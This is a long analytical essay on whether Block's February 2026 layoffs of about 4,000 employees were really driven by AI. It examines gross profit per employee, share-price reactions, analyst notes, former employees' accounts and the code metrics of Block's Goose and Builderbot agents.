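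The staff cut raises Block's earnings per employee more than growth does. Block would have earned $1.2 million per employee if it had kept all 10,205 employees and still reached $12.20 billion, compared with $1.73 million if it had cut its staff to 6,000 and not grown.

The new arrangement also explains little of the quarter that comes from growth. In November 2025, three months before it announced the layoffs, Block told investors to expect gross profit to grow 17% in 2026. In February it raised the forecast to 18%, a difference of about $100 million. Block may have been counting on AI tools in November too, but it expected almost all of this growth before it announced that 4,000 people would leave.

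Malik makes a similar mistake in the opposite direction. He writes that Block's forecast requires each remaining employee to "produce 2.6 times what they did in 2025", and calls this hard to believe. But the 2.6 figure measures growth in profit per person, not output per person. It comes from dividing adjusted operating income, not gross profit, by headcount: $3.2 billion among 6,000 people is $533,000 each, up from $204,000 the year before. Block could reach 2.6 without anyone working faster, because a layoff leaves fewer salaries to deduct from income and fewer people to divide it by.

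A rise in gross profit per employee can't prove that AI raised output. The ratio would jump by 70% whether the 4,000 people had been surplus for years or had been doing necessary work that AI took over, because gross profit would hold steady in both cases. It could also jump, at least for a while, if the work was necessary and nobody took it over, since shops would go on using Square's card readers and customers would go on repaying loans long after Block dismissed the people who built those products.

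Some of the gross profit for 2026 also comes from work the dismissed employees did before they left, but the year-end headcount excludes them. Missing the target would be more informative than meeting it. A sharp fall in gross profit would suggest that Block had needed the people it dismissed and that AI could not yet replace them.

### What the rise before 2026 shows

The increase in gross profit per employee from about $500,000 to $1 million by 2025 is better evidence for Ahuja, because layoffs explain less of it. Between 2024 and 2025, headcount fell by 10%, which multiplied the ratio by 1.11, while gross profit growth multiplied it by 1.17. On the same logarithmic basis as before, growth accounts for almost 60% of that year's rise. Block was already earning more gross profit with fewer employees before the February cut.

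That is also evidence against the claim that Block was still badly run in 2025, at least in its staffing, but it doesn't show that AI was responsible. In *Why Block's COO is tracking 'gross profit per employee'*, Estrada (2026) writes that the figure began to climb "as AI tools embedded more deeply" into Block's work, though she adds that new products and cost control also play a part.

The timing suggests that cost control explains the early improvement better than AI does. Block capped its headcount in November 2023, laid off about 1,000 people early in 2024 and merged its departments that July. Ahuja said in March 2026 that Block had been using Goose, its AI agent, for about 18 months, which means it started around September 2024. That was too late to explain much of the improvement in 2024, when by her figures the ratio rose by half, more than it did in 2025. Block's annual report for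 2025 also attributes the fall in headcount to "our cost efficiency goals and employee headcount cap", without mentioning AI in that passage.

Lending complicates the picture for 2025. In the fourth quarter, gross profit was $561 million higher than a year earlier, and about two thirds of the increase came from the category that includes loans and banking. Lending can expand quickly without many more employees, as long as the company has the money to lend. It also flatters gross profit, because Block deducts the loans that customers fail to repay only afterwards. With those losses taken out, gross profit per employee rose 24% in 2025 instead of 30%. (Block changed how it accounts for some loans that year, which made it record losses earlier, so the true difference is probably smaller.)

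AI may well have helped with the lending. Ahuja told Estrada that Block had built a credit-risk model in a fraction of the quarter such work used to take. If better models let Block lend more at the same rate of loss, some of the extra gross profit is due to AI. But she gave no figure for how much, and a company-wide ratio cannot separate AI's contribution from those of a larger loan book, a simpler structure and two years of job cuts. At its investor day in November 2025, Block (2025) said that automating the company had been its top priority for the year and was "still work in progress".

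## Were the cuts meant to show investors that Block was ready for AI?

Block's accounts show that it was expensive to run, but not why Dorsey chose February 2026 to lay off two-fifths of its staff. Aaron Zamost, who used to work for Dorsey, attributed the decision less to costs than to the need for established technology companies to look ready for AI. He saw a very large layoff as one way to do that.

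Zamost headed communications, policy and human resources at Square from 2015 to 2020. His essay appeared in the New York Times on 4 March 2026, six days after Block announced the layoffs. Its argument has several steps, some of which help Dorsey's case, though other writers have tended to quote it as a plain accusation of AI-washing.

### Zamost's argument

In *I Worked for Block. Its A.I. Job Cuts Aren’t What They Seem*, Zamost (2026) writes that nobody knows, "not even Block itself", whether AI has really made people's work unviable or is a "convenient and flashy new cover for typical corporate downsizing". As evidence, he cites the memo in which Dorsey conceded that Block might have eliminated some of the wrong roles. He attributes Block's lack of caution despite this uncertainty to Silicon Valley's culture, Dorsey's character and the "immense pressure on established tech companies to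 prove their A.I. credentials".

On culture, Zamost argues that engineers run Silicon Valley and see the world as engineers. He accepts that some AI coding tools have become "a real game-changer", and says a leader who has watched them improve can easily conclude that AI will "rip through" every other kind of work. He describes Dorsey as someone who bets heavily on early signs, and compares the layoffs to Dorsey's early adoption of Bitcoin and his decision to close Block's offices at the start of the Covid pandemic, before everyone else did.

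Zamost argues that when companies are under pressure to prove themselves, showing that they are ready for AI counts for more than knowing how to use it. Managers tracked how much their staff used AI tools, and the layoffs then forced the remaining employees to rely on those tools. Tangermann describes this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which executives at "AI first" companies push the tools on employees who often don't want them.

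If that is right, heavy use of AI at Block after February 2026 would not vindicate Dorsey. Someone who has lost half her team will use whatever help is left, whether or not it is as good as her former colleagues. The tracking has a similar weakness, because it counts how often people use a tool and not what they accomplish with it. An employee who fears for her job can use the tool more without getting more done. But if Dorsey was relying on such counts, he may have overestimated how much of Block's work AI was doing, which is not the same as misleading investors.

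Zamost also describes ordinary management problems behind the cuts. He writes that turf wars between executives left Block with duplicate teams "all over the organization" and, in his view, caused its headcount to triple in four years. He sees the layoffs of 2024, 2025 and early February 2026 as attempts to fix this. Former colleagues told him that the latest cuts shrank the policy team, which deals with governments and regulators, and eliminated diversity and inclusion roles. To him this "reads like standard prioritization and cost management, not an A.I.-driven reinvention".

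Beth Kowitt, a columnist at Bloomberg, reached a similar view in *Jack Dorsey's Mass Job Cuts Expose Tech's Bogus Narrative* (2026). She places the layoffs in a long Silicon Valley tradition of presenting business problems as visionary moves. The problems she says this hid at Block include Dorsey's absences, the pandemic expansion and his acquisitions. She too accepts that AI was a factor.

### How much could Zamost know?

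Zamost spent about five years close to Dorsey and ran the department responsible for hiring for part of that time, so he is a good source on how Dorsey makes decisions and how Square's executives treated each other. His account is much less useful for the events of 2026, because he had left more than five years earlier.

Zamost also missed most of the expansion he explains. Block added 9,150 employees between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, but only 1,642 of them, or 18%, by the end of 2020. He may well have seen the turf wars begin, but his claim that they caused the workforce to triple is based on inference or on what others told him. The claim is consistent with Dorsey's admission that he built separate structures for Square and Cash App. The two men disagree mainly about what to blame, with Dorsey citing his own design and Zamost citing rivalry among executives.

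The turf wars also matter less to the February layoffs than they first appear to. If the earlier rounds of cuts were already removing the duplicate teams, fewer were left for the last and largest round. Zamost doesn't estimate how many remained.

His examples of policy and diversity jobs come from unnamed former colleagues, without numbers. They are plausible, and a coding tool seems unlikely to replace someone who negotiates with regulators. But such teams are usually small. If 200 of the 4,000 dismissed employees had worked in them (an invented figure, and probably a generous one), they would account for 5% of the cut. The other cuts would also eliminate some support jobs, because a company of 6,000 people needs fewer recruiters and human resources staff than one of 10,000. Diversity roles may belong in that group. Policy roles fit less well, since dismissing engineers doesn't reduce the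 number of laws Block must follow.

Amrita Ahuja, the finance chief, unintentionally gave Zamost some support here. She told Fortune (2026) that leaders across Block planned the cuts around three principles:

- keeping its platforms resilient and trustworthy
- maintaining its ability to manage compliance and risk
- preserving its capacity to deliver the products it had planned

All three principles describe what Block needed to keep, not which tasks AI could already do. Any company cutting costs could adopt the same list, and diversity programmes would rank low on it with or without AI. Still, these principles were for deciding which jobs to protect, and Block may have had a separate view of how far AI allowed it to shrink overall.

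A current Block employee told the Guardian that the cuts were "posturing for the market". Unlike Zamost, this employee was working at Block when the layoffs happened. But the remark is a judgement about the motives of the chief executive and the board, and most employees don't attend the meetings where they decide on layoffs. The remark does show that at least one current employee shared the suspicion of outsiders and former staff.

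### Did Block reply?

Neither Dorsey nor the company appears to have answered Zamost directly. Dorsey came closest in an interview with Wired, which asked him whether the layoffs were AI-washing. According to Gizmodo's *The Curious Case of the Block ‘AI Layoffs’*, he said AI tools were "presenting a future that entirely changes how a company is structured" and called the layoffs "proactive". When Wired asked about overhiring, he said Block had looked "deeply at what the tools can do now" rather than trying to fix its cost and revenue per employee.

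Gizmodo calls the first answer "wishy-washy" and suspects that the two are inconsistent, since one concerns the future and the other the present. As Gizmodo acknowledges, they are consistent if Dorsey was projecting from what the tools could already do. But neither answer addresses Zamost's point, because Dorsey explained why he believed in the tools, and Zamost doesn't dispute that he did.

Gizmodo also makes Zamost's accusation more personal than he did. It presents the layoffs as Dorsey trying to "prove [his] A.I. credentials", but Zamost wrote "their", referring to established technology companies in general. He cited the pressure on those companies to explain why Block didn't move more cautiously. Such pressure can hurry a sincere decision without being the reason for it.

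The same article makes a better point about the smaller round of cuts earlier in February. Dorsey attributed those to performance and apparently didn't mention AI, although the tools he later credited were already available. The change of explanation fits Zamost's theory, since it came within a month and in a letter telling investors that AI had made a smaller company possible. But the explanations could also differ because the two rounds were separate decisions, and Dorsey would have had little reason to announce a new theory of the company when cutting staff for poor performance.

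Gizmodo doubts that Block was saving much money. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist who chose to leave, wrote on LinkedIn that Block had offered her a 75% pay rise to stay, or 90% with a one-time bonus. If all the remaining staff had received that offer, Block would have saved nothing. Assuming they had earned about the company average, 6,000 people on 1.75 times their old salaries would cost as much as 10,500 people on the old salaries, and Block had 10,205 before the layoffs. But Block forecast a much higher profit margin for 2026, so it can't have planned rises on this scale for everyone who remained. Takeda said she didn't know what others had received. Her offer suggests that Block worried about losing particular people after the layoffs, which is compatible with either account of its motives.

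### How the share price moved

Block's shares rose 24% in after-hours trading on Thursday 26 February, within hours of the layoff announcement, according to InvestmentNews' *Block shares surge after mass AI-fuelled layoffs* (2026). Kurtenbach (2026) reported a gain of more than 20% before the market opened on Friday. Part of the gain faded during the day, and the shares closed at $63.70, up 16.8%, according to TradingView's *Block Inc. (XYZ) Soars 16.8% on Strategic AI-Driven Restructuring*. Shetti and Saini wrote for Reuters during Friday's trading that a gain of that size would be Block's largest in a day since November 2022.

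The rest of the market was falling on Friday, with the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, down 0.8% an hour before trading closed. AP's *US stocks sink and oil prices rise* attributed this partly to investors again selling shares in software companies and other businesses they suspected AI-powered competitors would replace.

This is good evidence for the first step in Zamost's argument. Investors were punishing companies that looked likely to lose from AI, and Block, which sells software to shops and a payments app to consumers, could easily have looked like one of them. Its share price had already fallen a long way since early 2025. Its executives therefore had an obvious reason to show that the company would benefit from AI.

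InvestmentNews told financial advisers that the market was rewarding companies that made "visible, and sometimes painful, moves" to fit their workforces to AI, and warned that companies that only talked about AI might see their valuations fall. On this view, a company has to cut jobs to convince investors that it is ready for AI. But InvestmentNews based this partly on the jump in Block's share price, so the article is better evidence of what other chief executives learned from the layoffs than of what Dorsey was thinking beforehand.

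### What were investors rewarding?

Block announced its fourth-quarter results, a higher profit forecast, the job cuts and the AI explanation on the same day, so the change in its share price reflects investors' combined reaction to all four.

Economists who measure the effect of an announcement usually calculate an "abnormal return". They take the stock's actual return on the day and subtract the return they would have expected without the news, given how the market moved. In the simplest version, the expected return is just that of the market. For Block, that gives:

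16.8% − (−0.8%) = 17.6%

The calculation removes the general fall in share prices and suggests that the whole rise was specific to Block. It doesn't separate the effect of one piece of Block's news from another, so researchers often discard announcements made too close to a company's results. In an undergraduate thesis, *Impact of AI Adoption Announcements on Stock Returns in the Chinese Market*, Chen (2026) excluded every announcement made within seven days of a financial report, a rule that would have excluded Block's.

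The size of each piece of news still gives some idea of what mattered to investors. Block's results were good but, on at least one measure, close to what analysts expected. TIKR's *Block’s 40% Headcount Cut Unlocks 54% Profit Growth* puts adjusted EBITDA for the quarter at $930 million, 1.6% above the forecast of $915.2 million. A difference that small would rarely lift a large company's shares by a sixth. Other parts of the results, such as the 33% rise in Cash App's gross profit, may have impressed investors more.

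The forecast was a bigger surprise. Block forecast $3.2 billion of adjusted operating income for 2026, nearly a third more than the roughly $2.4 billion that its forecast gross profit would have produced at the 2025 margin of 20%. Investors had probably expected the margin to improve somewhat, so the real surprise was smaller. Still, higher expected profits could plausibly account for a 17% rise, even if investors gave Block no extra credit for looking ready for AI.

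Much of the higher forecast came from the job cuts, so those two pieces of news can't be fully separated even in principle. The AI explanation could have helped less directly, by persuading investors that Block would keep growing without the people it dismissed. A company that cuts two-fifths of its workforce has to convince shareholders that nothing important will break. It could tell them that AI will do the work or that the dismissed employees had too little to do, and an investor who believed the second explanation would have had just as much reason to buy the shares.

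### The analysts' notes

Notes that banks and research firms sent to clients give some idea of which reassurance professional investors accepted. Shetti and Saini quote the first four in the table below. Morgan Stanley's and Bank of America's reasons come from a summary by Circlo, a minor financial website, and Truist's come from TIKR. A price target is the level an analyst expects the shares to reach, usually within a year.

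| Analyst | View of Block after the announcement |
|---|---|
| Evercore ISI | The news is about how some companies may be run in future, and allows more profitable investment in growth |
| J.P. Morgan | Headcount returns towards pandemic-era levels, and gross profit per employee is far ahead of peers |
| Brett Horn, Morningstar | Margins should rise soon, but the long-term result of betting on AI is uncertain |
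| Matt Britzman, Hargreaves Lansdown | A mix of AI efficiency and "an overdue clean-up of corporate bloat" |
| Morgan Stanley | Upgrade, with the target raised from $72 to $93, for faster growth and a larger potential market |
| Bank of America | Target raised from $75 to $86, for growth in gross profit and a higher margin |
| Truist (18 March) | Upgrade, with the target raised from $72 to $77, for higher margins after the cuts |

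Only Evercore focused on a new way of running companies. Bank of America and Truist emphasised profit margins, which would rise after a large layoff whatever the reason. Morgan Stanley made one of the largest changes, and the reasons Circlo reports concern Block's growth, not its staff. TradingView nevertheless reported the same upgrade under a headline about "AI-driven restructuring".

Several analysts welcomed the cuts, or at least the higher margins, without fully accepting Dorsey's explanation. Britzman and Zachary Gunn both thought Block had been bloated. Horn expected better margins in the near term but wasn't sure Block could maintain them. If Dorsey was using AI to distract professional investors from his overhiring, he failed with these analysts, and that failure hardly affected the share price. This weakens the signalling theory, because it suggests investors might also have welcomed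 a frank announcement of cost cuts. However, seven analysts are a small part of the market, and other buyers may have cared much more about AI.

Investors' enthusiasm also cooled a little. In an article written after Truist's upgrade in March, TIKR gives a share price of $59.89. By then the shares had lost about two-fifths of their 27 February gain, though the price also reflects other market events during those weeks.

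### Do investors prefer layoffs that companies blame on AI?

Executives would have a strong motive for AI-washing if companies reliably gained more by blaming AI than by admitting to ordinary cost-cutting. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) makes part of this claim, stating that companies often see their shares rise when they present cuts as part of an AI strategy. But it cites a CBS News report for this and doesn't test it, because the paper studies which posts about layoffs attract attention on social media.

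The bank Goldman Sachs came closest to testing this when it matched layoff announcements with companies' earnings-season statements to investors and their subsequent share performance. According to Particle News's summary, shares fell by about 2% on average after layoffs that companies attributed to automation or restructuring, and fell further when companies spoke of "restructuring". Goldman linked the declines to the companies' finances. Those cutting jobs had weaker profit growth than others in their industry, and faster growth in debt, interest costs and capital spending.

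These findings help both sides. If shares usually fell after such layoffs, Dorsey had little reason to expect a 17% jump, and a plan to impress investors this way would have been risky. Shares seem to have fallen more when companies cited restructuring than when they cited automation, though, which would give executives a reason to prefer the AI explanation. Block spoke of restructuring in its legal filing and of AI in its shareholder letter. But Goldman's comparison doesn't prove that the wording caused the difference, because companies in worse trouble may be more likely to call their cuts a restructuring. Block was also unlike the typical company in the sample because its profits were growing fast.

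A later count points the same way as Goldman's average. CNBC followed 23 companies that had tied layoffs to AI and found that 13 were trading below their announcement-day price on 15 May 2026. The count shows that citing AI did not reliably bring a lasting gain in share price. Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026) goes further and presents it as proof that investors had turned against such cuts, but 13 out of 23 is close to what tossing a coin would produce. The count also has no comparison group of companies that cut jobs without mentioning AI, and prices weeks or months later reflect much besides the layoffs.

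Chen's thesis covers 104 announcements in China about adopting AI, not dismissing people. From the announcement to five trading days later, share prices rose on average 4.4% more than expected. The median was only 0.5%, so a few very large gains produced most of the average. Executives may remember the famous successes and overestimate how much a typical AI announcement will raise their share price.

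None of these sources compares companies that had similar results and layoffs but differed in whether they blamed AI, as a convincing study would.

### A welcome effect or an intended one?

Even proof that investors rewarded the AI explanation would not establish Dorsey's motive. People often benefit from decisions they made for other reasons, and chief executives hope shareholders will approve of most things they announce. The charge of AI-washing holds only if Dorsey would not have given this explanation, or not made this cut, without investors watching.

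Dorsey's letter to shareholders shows clearly that he wanted investors to see Block as ahead of other companies. Zamost is therefore right that the announcement displayed AI credentials. The display could still have been honest, since a company that believes it has found a better way to work will also want its shareholders to know.

Economists call an action a credible signal when it would do more harm to someone faking it than to someone sincere. A mass layoff can be such a signal, because a company with effective AI tools can keep running after losing 4,000 people, while one with useless tools would soon start to fail its customers. Overhiring weakens the signal, because if many of the dismissed employees had too little to do, Block could let them go fairly safely whether or not its AI worked. Investors would then learn more about its past overhiring than about its tools.

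Dorsey's history counts somewhat against the idea that he was mainly trying to impress investors. The early bets that Zamost lists, on Bitcoin and on closing the offices, were not obvious ways to please shareholders, and five months before the layoffs Block had annoyed some of them with an expensive staff event. *3 questions every CEO needs to ask* (Brady, 2026) quotes Stephen Miles, a leadership expert who also saw "self-belief" in the decision. But evidence about character is never very strong, and Dorsey could have had great faith in AI while also being concerned about Block's fallen share price.

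Ahuja told Fortune that there was no percentage target from the top and that leaders built their plans from the ground up. A company making cuts to impress investors would be more likely to start with an impressive number and then choose people to fit it. But Ahuja was defending her own decision, and the cuts left Block with almost exactly the headcount needed for Dorsey's goal of $2 million of gross profit per employee. Dorsey may have picked the goal after seeing the plans, but if he picked it first, it was effectively a headcount target.

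Internal documents could settle whether Block planned the cuts before Dorsey thought the AI tools were good enough. An earlier plan for the same 4,000 dismissals, or a board paper comparing how investors would receive an AI explanation and a plain cost cut, would be much stronger evidence of intent than the share price. No document of either kind has become public.

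## Could AI do the work of the people who were dismissed?

Dorsey's explanation for the layoffs is hard to believe if Block's AI tools could do little of the work of the 4,000 people the company dismissed. Block's evidence that the tools could do this work comes almost entirely from software engineering. Some workers who used the tools said AI had taken over much of their job, while others said people still had to correct nearly everything it wrote.

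### What Goose does

Goose lets a language model carry out tasks as well as write text. A user gives it a job, such as fixing a bug in an app. Goose passes the job to the model, carries out the step the model proposes (for example, opening a file or running a test) and returns the result so the model can choose the next step. Goose repeats this until the job is finished or it gets stuck.

According to DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity, Block's engineers can use Goose to fetch a task from Jira, where they track their work, and open a pull request. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues check before it becomes part of the product. Ahuja told Estrada that Goose also drafts emails and automates office routines.

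Block had been using Goose for about 18 months by March 2026. That is little evidence of how good Goose was, because it depends on language models for its reasoning, and those models changed a great deal over the period.

Ahuja was more cautious than Dorsey about how far automation had come. In Block's prepared remarks for its earnings call on the day of the layoffs, she said some automation projects were "nearly fully rolled out" but others were "earlier in their maturity". She did not say which departments the unfinished projects belonged to.

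### What 40% more code means

Ahuja's main figure was a rise of more than 40% since September 2025 in "production code shipped per engineer". Production code runs in the products customers use, so the figure leaves out drafts and experiments. That makes it a better measure than a count of everything the AI tools wrote.

Block's 40% figure measures the quantity of code shipped. Fortune (2026) reported it as a 40% jump in "developer productivity", which would mean that each engineer was getting 40% more useful work done. An engineer who solves a problem with 100 lines of code has shipped less than a colleague who needs 140, and has probably done the job better. Block did not say whether it counted lines, pull requests or something else.

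More code can also create more work for other people. When AI increased the code in production at Salesforce by 30%, it strained testing and review, and senior engineers would have had more to check if the company had not automated some of those steps. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* describes a similar problem before the company used AI agents. Its production code was growing seven times faster than its number of engineers, who spent a growing share of their time maintaining old code and less on new features. Block could automate some of this work too, but until it did, 40% more code would have meant less than 40% more progress.

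Using September as the starting point may also inflate the figure. Block held a three-day staff event in Oakland that month, and the 8,000 people who attended presumably shipped little code during it. September 2025 had 21 working days in the United States, so losing three would have cut the month's output by a seventh, and a return to normal would then look like a 17% rise. This matters only if Block used the whole of September as its starting point, and it has not said whether it did.

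However, Block had already been using Goose for about a year by then, and the 40% does not include whatever engineers gained from it during that year.

Block (2026) published a more specific figure in June, four months after it announced the cuts. Its coding agent Builderbot, which takes tasks from the tracking system and works on them with little supervision, merged about 1,500 pull requests a week, or 15% of all production code changes. That leaves about 8,500 a week that still did not come through Builderbot, though engineers may well have used other AI tools for many of them. The figure also counts a corrected typo the same as a new feature.

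### The risk model

Ahuja's other example was the credit-risk model that Block had built in a fraction of the quarter it would usually take. This is specialised work, so the example suggests that AI could help with more than routine programming.

It is only one project, though, and executives defending a decision will naturally pick a good one. Ahuja did not say how large the fraction was or how many people worked on the model. Building a model quickly also doesn't show that it is any good, which a lender finds out only once borrowers have had time to repay. And a team that finishes early can build another model instead of shrinking. Block had plenty of use for more models because its lending was growing fast.

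Neither of Ahuja's examples concerns customer support, compliance, sales or policy. AI may have been useful in those jobs too, but engineering figures can't establish that. Support agents help customers whose accounts are frozen, and compliance officers decide whether to report suspicious payments to the authorities. The number of these workers Block needs has almost nothing to do with how much code its engineers ship.

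*Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026) gives the example of Salesforce, which cut 4,000 support jobs and cited AI. This makes large savings in support at Block more plausible. But Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so it had a commercial reason to advertise the result, and Block published no comparable figure.

### How Block decided how many people to keep

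Ahuja said that leaders planned the cuts from the ground up, without a percentage target. Dorsey later gave a similar account on a podcast, quoted by Burleigh (2026), in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process*. After trying out new AI models over the December holidays, he and his colleagues asked for the "minimal number of people" that Block would need to:

- keep its services running all the time
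- comply fully with its regulators
- grow as it had promised investors, while rebuilding the company around AI

According to Burleigh, the leaders also asked how many people they would need to start Block today with the latest tools, and arrived at a reduction of about 40%.

Dorsey's account supports Ahuja's claim that the number came out of the planning. But the number is poor evidence of what AI could do, because almost any large company that asked for the minimum would find it could shrink. The reduction would include people who had too little to do, people whose projects the company was willing to drop, and people whose work AI could take over. Block has never published separate figures for these groups.

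The two executives describe the speed of the decision differently. Ahuja called it "a two-year journey" and "not an overnight decision", while Dorsey said Block went from exploring the idea to carrying it out in three weeks. Both can be right if Ahuja meant the years spent building AI into the company and Dorsey meant the decision to cut. But three weeks is very little time to test whether AI can do the jobs of 4,000 people, so the leaders must have relied heavily on their own estimates. They kept some extra staff in case those estimates were wrong, and Dorsey admitted on the podcast that mistakes had happened.

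Block was also still recruiting shortly before the cuts. Estrada (2026) reports in *She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job* that Debbie O'Brien, an engineer in Spain who worked on Goose and helped developers use AI agents, lost her job weeks after she joined. A company that had long known which jobs AI would make unnecessary would probably not have filled one of them so late, so her case fits Dorsey's three-week timeline better than Ahuja's two-year one.

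The planning "from the ground up" may not have involved ordinary managers. Ivan Ureña-Valdes, a data analyst who had worked at Block for nearly four years, concluded from the secrecy that the decisions "were made very high up", according to Briefly's summary of his essay for Business Insider. He was guessing, and the secrecy is weak evidence because companies usually keep layoffs secret. But if only senior leaders took part, the people who knew best which tasks the tools could handle had little say in the plan.

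Ahuja also conceded that the remaining employees would take on more work in the near term. Some extra work is normal in any reorganisation, as people hand over projects and learn new systems, but her concession means that AI was not yet doing all of the dismissed employees' work in March 2026.

### Which departments lost people?

Block has not published a breakdown of the cuts by department. The day after the announcement, Kurtenbach reported that it was unclear which employees would lose their jobs and where. The following week, Fortune was still asking whether those who stayed were "mostly technical people".

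The WARN Act often requires American employers to notify state governments of mass layoffs. Kadoa's *Block Layoffs & WARN Notices* lists two notices that Block filed on 26 February 2026, covering 83 workers in Arizona and 61 in Colorado. Those 144 people are about 3% of the cut, and the list sorts them by state, not by occupation. All the notices Kadoa counts for Block since 2021 cover only 1,197 workers, so they can't show how the layoffs were split between engineers and other workers.

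Josh Bersin's *Is Block’s Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* reports that LinkedIn showed around 13,000 Block employees, most of them in engineering. That total is nearly 3,000 too high, probably because many former employees had not updated their profiles, but the proportion in engineering may be about right. If it is, and the cuts fell evenly across the workforce, more than half of the people dismissed were engineers, and Block's coding figures are relevant to most of the jobs lost.

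The layoffs may not have fallen evenly across jobs. Ahuja expected Block to keep hiring in sales and AI-focused engineering, which suggests that it valued those jobs more than others. The dismissed employees who spoke publicly include engineers and a data analyst, while Zamost's former colleagues pointed to policy and diversity roles. A few cases can show that the cuts reached several kinds of work, but not how the cuts were divided among them.

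The dispute depends partly on what jobs the 4,000 dismissed people held. If 3,000 of them had been engineers, Block's evidence would concern the work they did, and the argument would be about how much of it AI could do. If 3,000 had worked in support, compliance and administration, Block would have published almost nothing to show that AI could replace them.

### What the workers said about the tools

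The Guardian interviewed seven current and dismissed Block workers and allowed them to speak anonymously. At least one estimated that people had to edit about 95% of the code changes AI wrote. The interviewees also described errors by customer service chatbots and limits on using AI in regulated work.

The 95% figure and Block's could both be true. Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to write a change by hand, but seven to check and correct one drafted by AI. She would edit every change and still finish 43% more of them in the same time. The estimate does show that AI could rarely be left to write code alone, so Block could not replace an engineering team with Goose. Block could still have needed fewer engineers, but working out how many fewer would require knowing how long the editing took.

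Chatbot errors are similarly hard to interpret without numbers. Human support agents make mistakes too. A bot that correctly answers half of all questions could save a lot of labour if it passes the rest to a person, but one that gives confident wrong answers may create more work than it saves, especially on questions about somebody's money.

The limits in regulated work are probably the hardest for Block to get around. The company runs a bank and lends to consumers, and somebody has to answer to the authorities when it refuses a loan or misses a case of money laundering. AI can gather the documents and draft a report for that person, but much of the time saved is lost if they have to check everything carefully.

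The seven interviewees amount to less than 0.1% of Block's workforce at the time, and people who agree to talk to a journalist after a layoff are not a random sample. Anonymity lets current employees criticise the company without risking their jobs, but it also makes their claims harder to check. In a separate set of interviews, according to Josh Bersin, Business Insider spoke to seven employees and none was clear how Block's transformation would work, which is evidence of poor communication more than of weak tools.

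Dismissed workers could describe only what AI did at Block until about the end of February 2026, when they lost access to its systems. This is the right period for judging whether AI could do the work when Block made the cuts, so later advances don't make the workers wrong. But some of their impressions may have been out of date even then. According to Gizmodo, Dorsey told Wired that the tools had improved sharply in December 2025, so anyone who had formed an opinion that autumn would have been describing weaker tools.

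People who have just lost their jobs have an understandable reason to insist that AI could not do their work, and Block's executives had a decision and a profit forecast to defend. The most credible accounts are therefore those that go against the speaker's interests.

A dismissed machine learning engineer, identified only as Kenji, had worked on systems that detect fraud automatically, and realised before the layoffs that he was "not doing that much of the work anymore". Tangermann, in *A Machine Learning Engineer Thought He Was Safe From AI Layoffs*, quotes his interview with Business Insider, in which he said that a tool could often take over a task after someone had shown it "once or twice". He thought that employees had spent the past year laying the foundations for their own replacement. Ureña-Valdes likewise wrote that he had seen AI "automating tasks away" at Block and had expected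 to lose his job eventually, though not so soon.

Neither man had any obvious reason to help Dorsey, and both had seen the tools at work firsthand. Their accounts make it hard to argue that AI was irrelevant to the cuts. But both did technical work with data or code, where AI was strongest, and both describe it taking over tasks rather than whole jobs. Kenji said he "didn't think [he] was quite there yet" when he considered whether he might be made redundant.

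### Why offer a data scientist 75% more?

Block offered Naoko Takeda, a data scientist, a 75% pay rise to stay, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Dorsey's story. If AI could do most of a data scientist's work, Block would have had little reason to pay her so much more. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Gizmodo, Takeda called it "shameful and dehumanizing" to gain from a layoff in which half her colleagues lost their jobs.

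The offer has at least two possible explanations. Takeda may have been about to inherit her former colleagues' work, in which case Block was paying one person to do the jobs of several. Or AI may have made skilled employees much more valuable, because one data scientist with good tools could now do the work of a team. Dorsey would presumably prefer the second explanation, which fits what he told shareholders about smaller teams. The offer alone can't show which is right, and Takeda didn't say in her account how well the tools worked.

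Others probably received offers too. Dorsey said on the podcast that acting early let Block be more generous, "even for the people that we're asking to stay". Large retention payments are a sensible precaution, since the best employees often look for other jobs after a layoff of this size.

### How much of the cut could AI account for?

If each engineer gets 40% more done, which is Block's own figure, the same work needs 71% as many engineers (1 ÷ 1.4), so a company could dismiss at most about 29% of them without losing output. To cut from 10,205 people to about 6,000 without losing output, everyone in the company would have to get 70% more done.

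The table applies the same calculation to the whole workforce. It assumes that engineers made up 60% of the workforce, which is a guess based on Bersin's word "most", and that Block wanted to do as much work as before.

| Assumption about AI's effect | Jobs it could replace | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the extra code is useful, no gain outside engineering | about 1,000 | 10% |
| All of the extra code is useful, no gain outside engineering | about 1,750 | 17% |
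| The same, plus a 20% gain for everyone else | about 2,400 | 24% |
| A 40% gain for every employee | about 2,900 | 29% |
| *Actual cut* | *about 4,200* | *41%* |

The evidence Block had published by March 2026 supports an estimate between the first two rows, meaning that AI could do the work of roughly a quarter to two fifths of the people dismissed. The third row is possible, since AI probably also helped in support and administration, but Block gave no figures for those departments. Even the fourth row, which applies the best result from engineering to every lawyer and salesperson, leaves about 1,300 of the cuts unexplained.

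These estimates of what AI could already do could be too low, because engineers may have gained a good deal from Goose before September 2025, and some of the slack from those gains may still have been there in February. The estimates could also be too high, because Block wanted to develop products faster after the cuts than before. Still, it seems very unlikely that the errors are large enough for AI to have been doing the work of all 4,000 people at the time. The rest of the cut must have come from surplus staff, abandoned projects, heavier workloads for those who stayed, or a bet that better tools would come.

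Block could narrow the range considerably by publishing:

- the number of jobs it cut in each department, and how many of them it later refilled or gave to contractors
- code shipped per engineer over several years, together with how often that code caused faults or had to be withdrawn
- the share of support requests that AI resolved without a person, and how many of those customers had to ask again
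- the time that compliance staff spent on each case before and after they got AI tools, and how many cases were waiting

The most useful figures would come from before the layoffs. Teams at a company as large as Block rarely all adopt a new tool at once, so Block could compare teams that adopted Goose early with similar teams that started later. If the early adopters got much more done with the same number of people, without more faults or complaints, that would be real evidence that AI could replace some of their colleagues. Figures from after February 2026 are harder to use because by then Block had changed its tools, teams and workload at the same time.

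## Did Block cut jobs because of what it expected AI to do?

When Block announced the layoffs in February 2026, AI could probably do the work of fewer than half of the people Block dismissed. Dorsey may still have given his real reason, because much of what he said was about what AI would be able to do next. A cut is anticipatory if managers make it because they expect AI to do the work soon, rather than because it already does.

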